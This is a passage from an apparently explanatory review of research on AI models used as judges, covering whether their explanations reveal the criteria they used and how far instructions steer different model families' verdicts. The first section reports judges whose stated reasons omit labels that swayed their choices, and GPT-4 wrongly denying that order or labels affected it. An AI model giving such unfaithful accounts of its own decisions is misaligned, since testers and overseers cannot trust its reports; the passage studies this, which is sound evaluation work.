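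### Does the judge's explanation show which criterion it used?

Judges can be wrong about their own behaviour, so asking one to explain its choice may not reveal what it compared. When Brucks and Toubia asked GPT-4 whether order or labels would influence its answer, it replied that neither would, but their experiments showed that both did.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested judges' explanations more systematically in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six older AI judges chose the better response in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers added invented labels, for example dating one response to 2025 and the other to 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again.

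They measured how much more often a judge picked the first response when it had one label rather than the other. They also counted how often the judge mentioned the label in its explanation. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge and material | Labels | Change in how often it picked the first response | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 30 points | 0% |
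| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Black or white author | 0 points | 25% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the newer response, but their explanations never mentioned its date. A quarter of Gemma's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels had no overall effect on its choices. An explanation can therefore leave out something that influenced the verdict and include something that didn't. The labels might still have influenced some of Gemma's verdicts, though, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall result.

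The explanations may have been less informative because the prompt asked for the chosen response first and a brief reason afterwards. The judges therefore probably settled on a verdict before writing their reasons. Some of the labels could also be relevant to quality, since a factual answer from 1950 may be out of date. A judge could then be justified in using the date, but it should still mention the date in its explanation.

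Putting the reason first doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation either. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) used a format that placed the justification before the verdict. Four judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, checked whether 320 AI-written texts followed their instructions. Each judge answered the same questions about each text 90 times at temperature zero. On average, the verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

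The reasons were much less stable. Shergadwala grouped equivalent reasons and measured the share of runs that fell in the largest group. The share was 19% when the judges checked whether a performance review kept to 200 words, because they gave different word counts from one run to the next. It was 35% when they checked whether a career statement was action-oriented, and 96% when they checked whether a review included at least two project examples, which they could quote from the text.

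Some of this instability is harmless. A judge that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in another is applying the 200-word limit both times, even if its counts are inaccurate. A career statement can also contain several action verbs, and a judge that cites a different one each time may be right every time. But a tester who reads a single explanation can't tell whether the judge would give the same reason again.

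Neither study used similarity judgments, but a similarity judge could fail in the same ways. If a judge told to compare by size picks the tennis ball and explains that it is about as wide as an orange, the judge may still have picked the ball because it was listed first. If the judge picks another fruit and explains that both objects are fruit, the explanation is more useful because it points to a criterion that the prompt didn't request. The tester can then check whether kind influenced the verdict by replacing the chosen fruit with a non-fruit of the same size.

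Asking for an explanation can change the verdict, as it changed GPT-4's order and label biases. If one prompt asks for a reason and the other doesn't, the tester can't attribute a difference in verdicts to the criterion. Explanations collected in a separate run may describe different verdicts from the ones the tester is trying to understand.

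## Do model families differ in how far instructions control them?

Instructions control some judges more than others, but models within a family often differ as much as models from different families. The widest gap is between leading commercial models and small open ones, which differ in size as well as family, so the gap can't be attributed to family alone. Most studies that compare families tested judgments of quality, safety or accuracy, so applying their results to similarity is an inference.

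### What a fair comparison needs

The tester should give every model the same items and prompts, and compare how much each model's verdicts change when the criterion changes. Accuracy under one criterion doesn't measure this. *PRBench* (2025) compared AI judges with experts who had checked answers to professional questions against a rubric. Agreement with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.589. The OpenAI models scored higher than the Anthropic model, but Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and the criteria never changed, so these figures are weak evidence of how far instructions control either family.

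Each model also needs its own noise floor, because the floor can differ widely even within a family, as it did between the two Claude judges that Ayyagari reran.

Differences in settings can look like differences between families. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning and a limit of 128,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with maximum reasoning and 64,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B with no reasoning and 4,000 tokens. These settings are sensible for testing how well each judge can do, but a gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama would combine the effects of family, size, age and reasoning.

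Finally, a comparison needs several models per family. Suppose the models in each family vary around the family's average with a standard deviation of σ, and the test measures each model with an error of s. With k models per family, the standard error of the difference between two family averages is

SE = √(2(σ² + s²) / k)

If σ is 10 percentage points and s is 3, the standard error is 14.8 points with one model per family and 7.4 with four. Adding items reduces only s, so with one model per family the standard error would still be 14.1 points even with unlimited items.

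*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) has a design closer to this, with four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. According to a summary in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the only robust gain in accuracy was from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up.

### Naming a criterion and adding a rubric

The clearest older comparison of how families respond to more detailed instructions comes from Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They used eight sets of texts that people had already scored, including news summaries, stories and solutions to reasoning problems. The sets covered 34 criteria between them. Judges scored the texts with three prompts:

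- a generic prompt, which asked for the quality of the text without naming a criterion
- a named-criterion prompt, which added only a name, such as "Logicality"
- a full-rubric prompt, which also defined the criterion and described each score, from a story full of absurd things (1) to one that completely fits common sense (5)

The table shows the average correlation between each judge's scores and people's.

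| Judge | Generic | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised the correlation by 0.04 to 0.05 for every judge except Mistral. A generic prompt does not specify whether to score a story for logic or for surprise, so this gain suggests that five of the six judges used the name to some extent.

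The full rubric had more varied effects. It helped Mistral and the smaller Llama model most, did almost nothing for the two GPT models and made Phi-3 worse. But the gain also differed within the Llama family, at 0.058 for the smaller model and 0.018 for the larger one. That difference is larger than the one between the larger Llama model and Mistral.

A small gain from the rubric has two possible explanations. Let p be the score a judge would give by its own standard, r the score the rubric requires, and w the weight the judge gives to the rubric, from 0 to 1. Then

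change in score = w(r − p)

Adding the rubric changes nothing if the judge ignores it (w = 0) or already scores by the same standard (r = p). Suppose the rubric requires a 2 for an absurd story. A judge that would have given the story a 2 anyway will keep its score, and so will a judge that gives it a 4 regardless of the rubric.

Murugadoss and colleagues favour the second explanation for GPT-4 Turbo, since its scores agreed most closely with people's even with the generic prompt. This is plausible, but a correlation of 0.469 leaves a lot of room for improvement. Some of that improvement may be impossible because people disagree with one another, and the average correlations don't show how much.

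The rubric helped more with unusual criteria, which fits the formula. For one set of stories, the average correlation across the judges rose from 0.273 with the named criterion to 0.340 with the full rubric. For news summaries, it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376. Models probably interpret "fluent summary" more conventionally than "surprising story", so r and p should differ more for the stories.

To measure w, the weight a judge gives a rubric, a tester has to give each judge a rubric that contradicts its own standard. Murugadoss and colleagues didn't test contradictory instructions, leaving them to future work, so we can't tell from their results which model family gives a rubric the most weight.

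They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. Mistral's perplexity had a correlation of 0.324 with people's scores, a stronger correlation than that of the scores it gave under any prompt. Mistral may have learned more about quality than its answers showed, like the small models whose internal representations matched people's similarity judgments better than their answers did. A weak response to an instruction can therefore come from difficulty in producing a score.

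### New criteria compared with a new judge

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) compares the effect of changing the criteria with the effect of changing the judge. It used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge chooses between two models' answers to difficult requests. The 500 coding and mathematics requests and the answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, stayed the same throughout. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts determined whether one model won or the two tied.

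The usual judge was GPT-4.1, with criteria that included helpfulness, relevance and concision. Yorke replaced these with criteria that put accuracy first, even when the less accurate answer was more helpful. In other runs, Yorke kept the original criteria and replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reversal in the table means the win went from one model to the other, and changes to or from a tie are not counted.

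| What changed | Outcomes that changed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain rerun) | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy-first criteria | 26.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 gives only a verdict, without reasoning | 41.6% | 4.0% |

The choice of judge affected outcomes more than the change to accuracy-first criteria did. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini changed outcomes 19.0 percentage points more often than repeating GPT-4.1 did, and switching to Claude changed them about 15 points more often. The accuracy-first criteria changed outcomes 6.7 points more often than rerunning the two prompts did on average.

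Yorke gave the accuracy-first criteria only to GPT-4.1, so the results don't show that Claude or Gemini is harder to control. The study also has no human labels showing how many outcomes should have changed. The more accurate answer is often also the more helpful one, so GPT-4.1's 6.7-point change could be close to what the new criteria required or far below it.

The comparison between judges was also less controlled than the comparison between criteria. Yorke ran Claude and Gemini once each in May 2026, so neither has its own noise floor. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 with the different criteria on a single day in October, with repeats. Claude also had a lower cap on output length, and Gemini ran with its internal reasoning switched off.

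Asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, which also removed several other instructions, changed more outcomes than either switch between model families did. Most of these changes were new ties, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The noise floor fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. A tester who ran one family with reasoning and another without it could mistake the extra ties or the lower noise floor for a family trait. However, switching judges caused about twice as many reversals as removing the reasoning, so format does not seem to explain every difference between the judges.

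Average scores would have hidden most of this. Switching to Gemini moved GPT-4.1 mini's overall score by only 0.18 points out of 100, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

### Replacing a judge with a newer version

A model family changes with each release, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested this by having old and new versions of each judge score machine learning research proposals with the same rubric. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

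| Old and new judge | Change in scores |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of the new scores were identical |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient |

The last row compares a cheaper model with a more capable one of the same generation, using only 48 proposals. Even without that row, newer versions weren't consistently stricter or more lenient.

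Replacing the judge model also changed which proposals were in the top 30%. Replacing an open model with its successor changed 34% to 52% of that group, 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same versions did. Replacing it with a model from another family changed 40% to 77%, 20 to 64 points more than a rerun. Switching families usually changed more of the group, but the ranges overlap, so a new version can change as much as a new family.

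These scores were all given under a fixed rubric, but one part of the study comes closer to measuring control because it changed the text in the prompt. The researchers gave judges a list of defects that belonged to a different proposal and should have had no effect. On sound proposals, the list lowered the older Qwen model's scores by 0.95 points and the newer one's by 0.30. The Gemma models' scores fell by about as much as the newer Qwen model's. Testing only the older Qwen model would have suggested that Qwen judges are much easier to sway than Gemma judges, but that difference was gone in the next release.

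The wording of a prompt can create an apparent difference between model families, as it did with the new Mistral model. The model wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave almost all the proposals the same score. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the variation in scores, raising their standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53. The rewording had no such effect on the older version. A tester who used only the original prompt could have concluded that Mistral judges ignore the rubric.

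### Current models and more detailed prompts

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the broadest comparison of recent judges. It covers ten models from seven developers, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one task, the judges compared answers to 600 difficult exam questions with the correct answers. In two others, they rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences.

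On the exam questions, the judges' average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, but more detailed instructions changed the kind of mistake they made. Accepting wrong answers made up 81.3% of their errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt containing principles and examples. This share fell for nine of the ten models. Judges from many families can therefore respond to detail in a similar way, although the prompts never changed the definition of a correct answer.

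The same task showed a possible difference between model families. On 124 items where at least 90% of the combinations of model and settings agreed, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120b erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Finding the same tendency in three OpenAI models is better evidence of a family trait than finding it in one. But the judges made few errors on these items, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only Google judge, and another Gemini model had written the answers, so it may have favoured answers from its own family. The difference is also in how strict the judges are, not in how far instructions can change their strictness.

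Across twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on a scale from 0 to 100. A ranking of model families based on one prompt could easily reverse with a different prompt.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort, which made no reliable difference to the verdicts. They didn't rerun identical prompts, so the changes between those two settings are a rough guide to the noise. On the exam questions, 2.0% of verdicts changed with the effort, 2.5% with the amount of detail and 4.1% with the model. On the 47 most ambiguous items, the figures were 13.5%, 17.5% and 36.5%. The model therefore mattered more than the amount of detail. In Yorke's study, it also mattered more than the change of criteria.

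### Judges with conflicting criteria

Unlike these studies, Xiong and colleagues gave several model families the same items under two criteria that require different verdicts. The items were answers to questions about images. The table shows the share of required flips that some of the judges made. A judge made a required flip when it gave the right verdict under both of the conflicting criteria.

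| Judge | Open-ended questions | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 42.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 35.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| InternVL3 78B | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 30.3% | 39.5% |

The two Qwen models differ by 18 and 20 points, far more than GPT-5 differs from Claude. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because the small InternVL model did about as well as a model nearly ten times larger. Newer models weren't always better either, since GPT-5 made fewer of the required flips than GPT-4o on open-ended questions.

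On reasoning problems, all four OpenAI models did better than Claude and both Gemini models. This is the most direct evidence that model families differ in following changed criteria, but it is weak for some models. With 281 conflicts, each figure has a standard error of at least 3 points, and GPT-4o was only 2 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. o4-mini scored 65.8%, a more convincing lead. Xiong and colleagues also used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to select hard items, which may have affected those three judges' results differently from the others'. On open-ended questions, OpenAI's models had no consistent lead over Claude.

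*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on conflicts between a user's values and style preferences. A judge read a description of a user and had to pick the reply the user would prefer. In some pairs, one reply matched the user's values but was in a style the user disliked, while the other was in a style the user liked but matched their values less well. The judges included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two models trained specifically to predict preferences.

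When the prompt described both kinds of preference without prioritising either, all six favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points. Families can therefore share a default criterion. This default doesn't seem to come from a lack of information about values, because the judges still favoured style when the researchers gave them four statements about each.

The judges' default preferences differed more. Without a description of the user, Gemini preferred concise replies, while the other five preferred long ones. When the prompt described the user's values, asking a judge to reason before answering raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points and Qwen's by 2 to 4, but it didn't help Gemini or Llama. Ghate and colleagues had switched off Gemini's internal reasoning and limited its output to 800 tokens, so its result may reflect those settings rather than the model family.

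### Controlling generated text

Studies that compare how controllable models are more often test what they write than how they judge. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions while expressing a certain personality, sentiment or use of language. The instructions had three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the first was to answer enthusiastically, the second to use celebratory emphasis and the third to use the word "hooray". GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it followed the instruction.

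The table averages the scores over the three subjects and three levels.

| Prompt | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Instruction | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Instruction and three examples | 2.81 | 2.96 | 3.10 |

Gemma scored highest with an instruction alone, but it had also started highest, and the instruction raised all three scores by the same 2.1 points. With examples, Gemma came last. The families' ranking therefore depends on whether the tester compares final scores or gains, and on whether the prompt contains examples.

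Despite the equal gains, the models also differed on particular instructions. When the prompt required a specific language feature, such as including "i.e.", Qwen scored 3.00 and Llama 1.89. Examples raised Llama's score to 2.86, so much of its difficulty may have been in understanding the instruction.

These results are weak evidence about judges, because a model that can write "hooray" on request may still be unable to ignore enthusiasm when it compares two texts. The study also tested only one model from each of three families, all of them old, and used another model for the scoring.

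### Which differences appear in more than one study?

Two studies, by Yorke and by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, found that changing the model altered more verdicts than changing the criteria or adding detail. However, neither study shows that instructions control one model family better than another.

More than one study gives some evidence that small open models are at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues found this with conflicting criteria, and Ghate and colleagues found that information about values influenced large judges the most. But when Casanova and colleagues tried to correct models on toxicity, the larger ones weren't consistently easier to correct.

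Each of the more specific differences comes from a single study. These differences include OpenAI's lead on conflicting criteria for reasoning problems, its judges' strictness on exam answers, and Claude models' errors when a rule counted only ball sports as unsafe. They also include the high similarity scores that the three GPT-5.6 models gave to altered documents, which concern how the models used a scale under a single definition.

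Some studies changed the similarity criterion for more than one family, but their comparisons are narrow. In the experiment with round objects, naming size affected the maps of the two Gemma models differently, so the results don't show a family trait. On images, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people more often than GPT-5.4 when the prompt named an aspect, but this could be due to better vision. On sentence pairs with a stated condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better than GPT-4o, but that compares only one model from each family.

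A tester could get a better answer by giving 60 conflict triads about size and kind to four models from each of four families, with similar reasoning settings. Testing each triad five times under both criteria and in both orders would take 1,200 judgments per model, or 19,200 in total. If models within a family vary as much as in the earlier calculation, even this test could reliably detect a difference between two families only if it were roughly 21 points or more.
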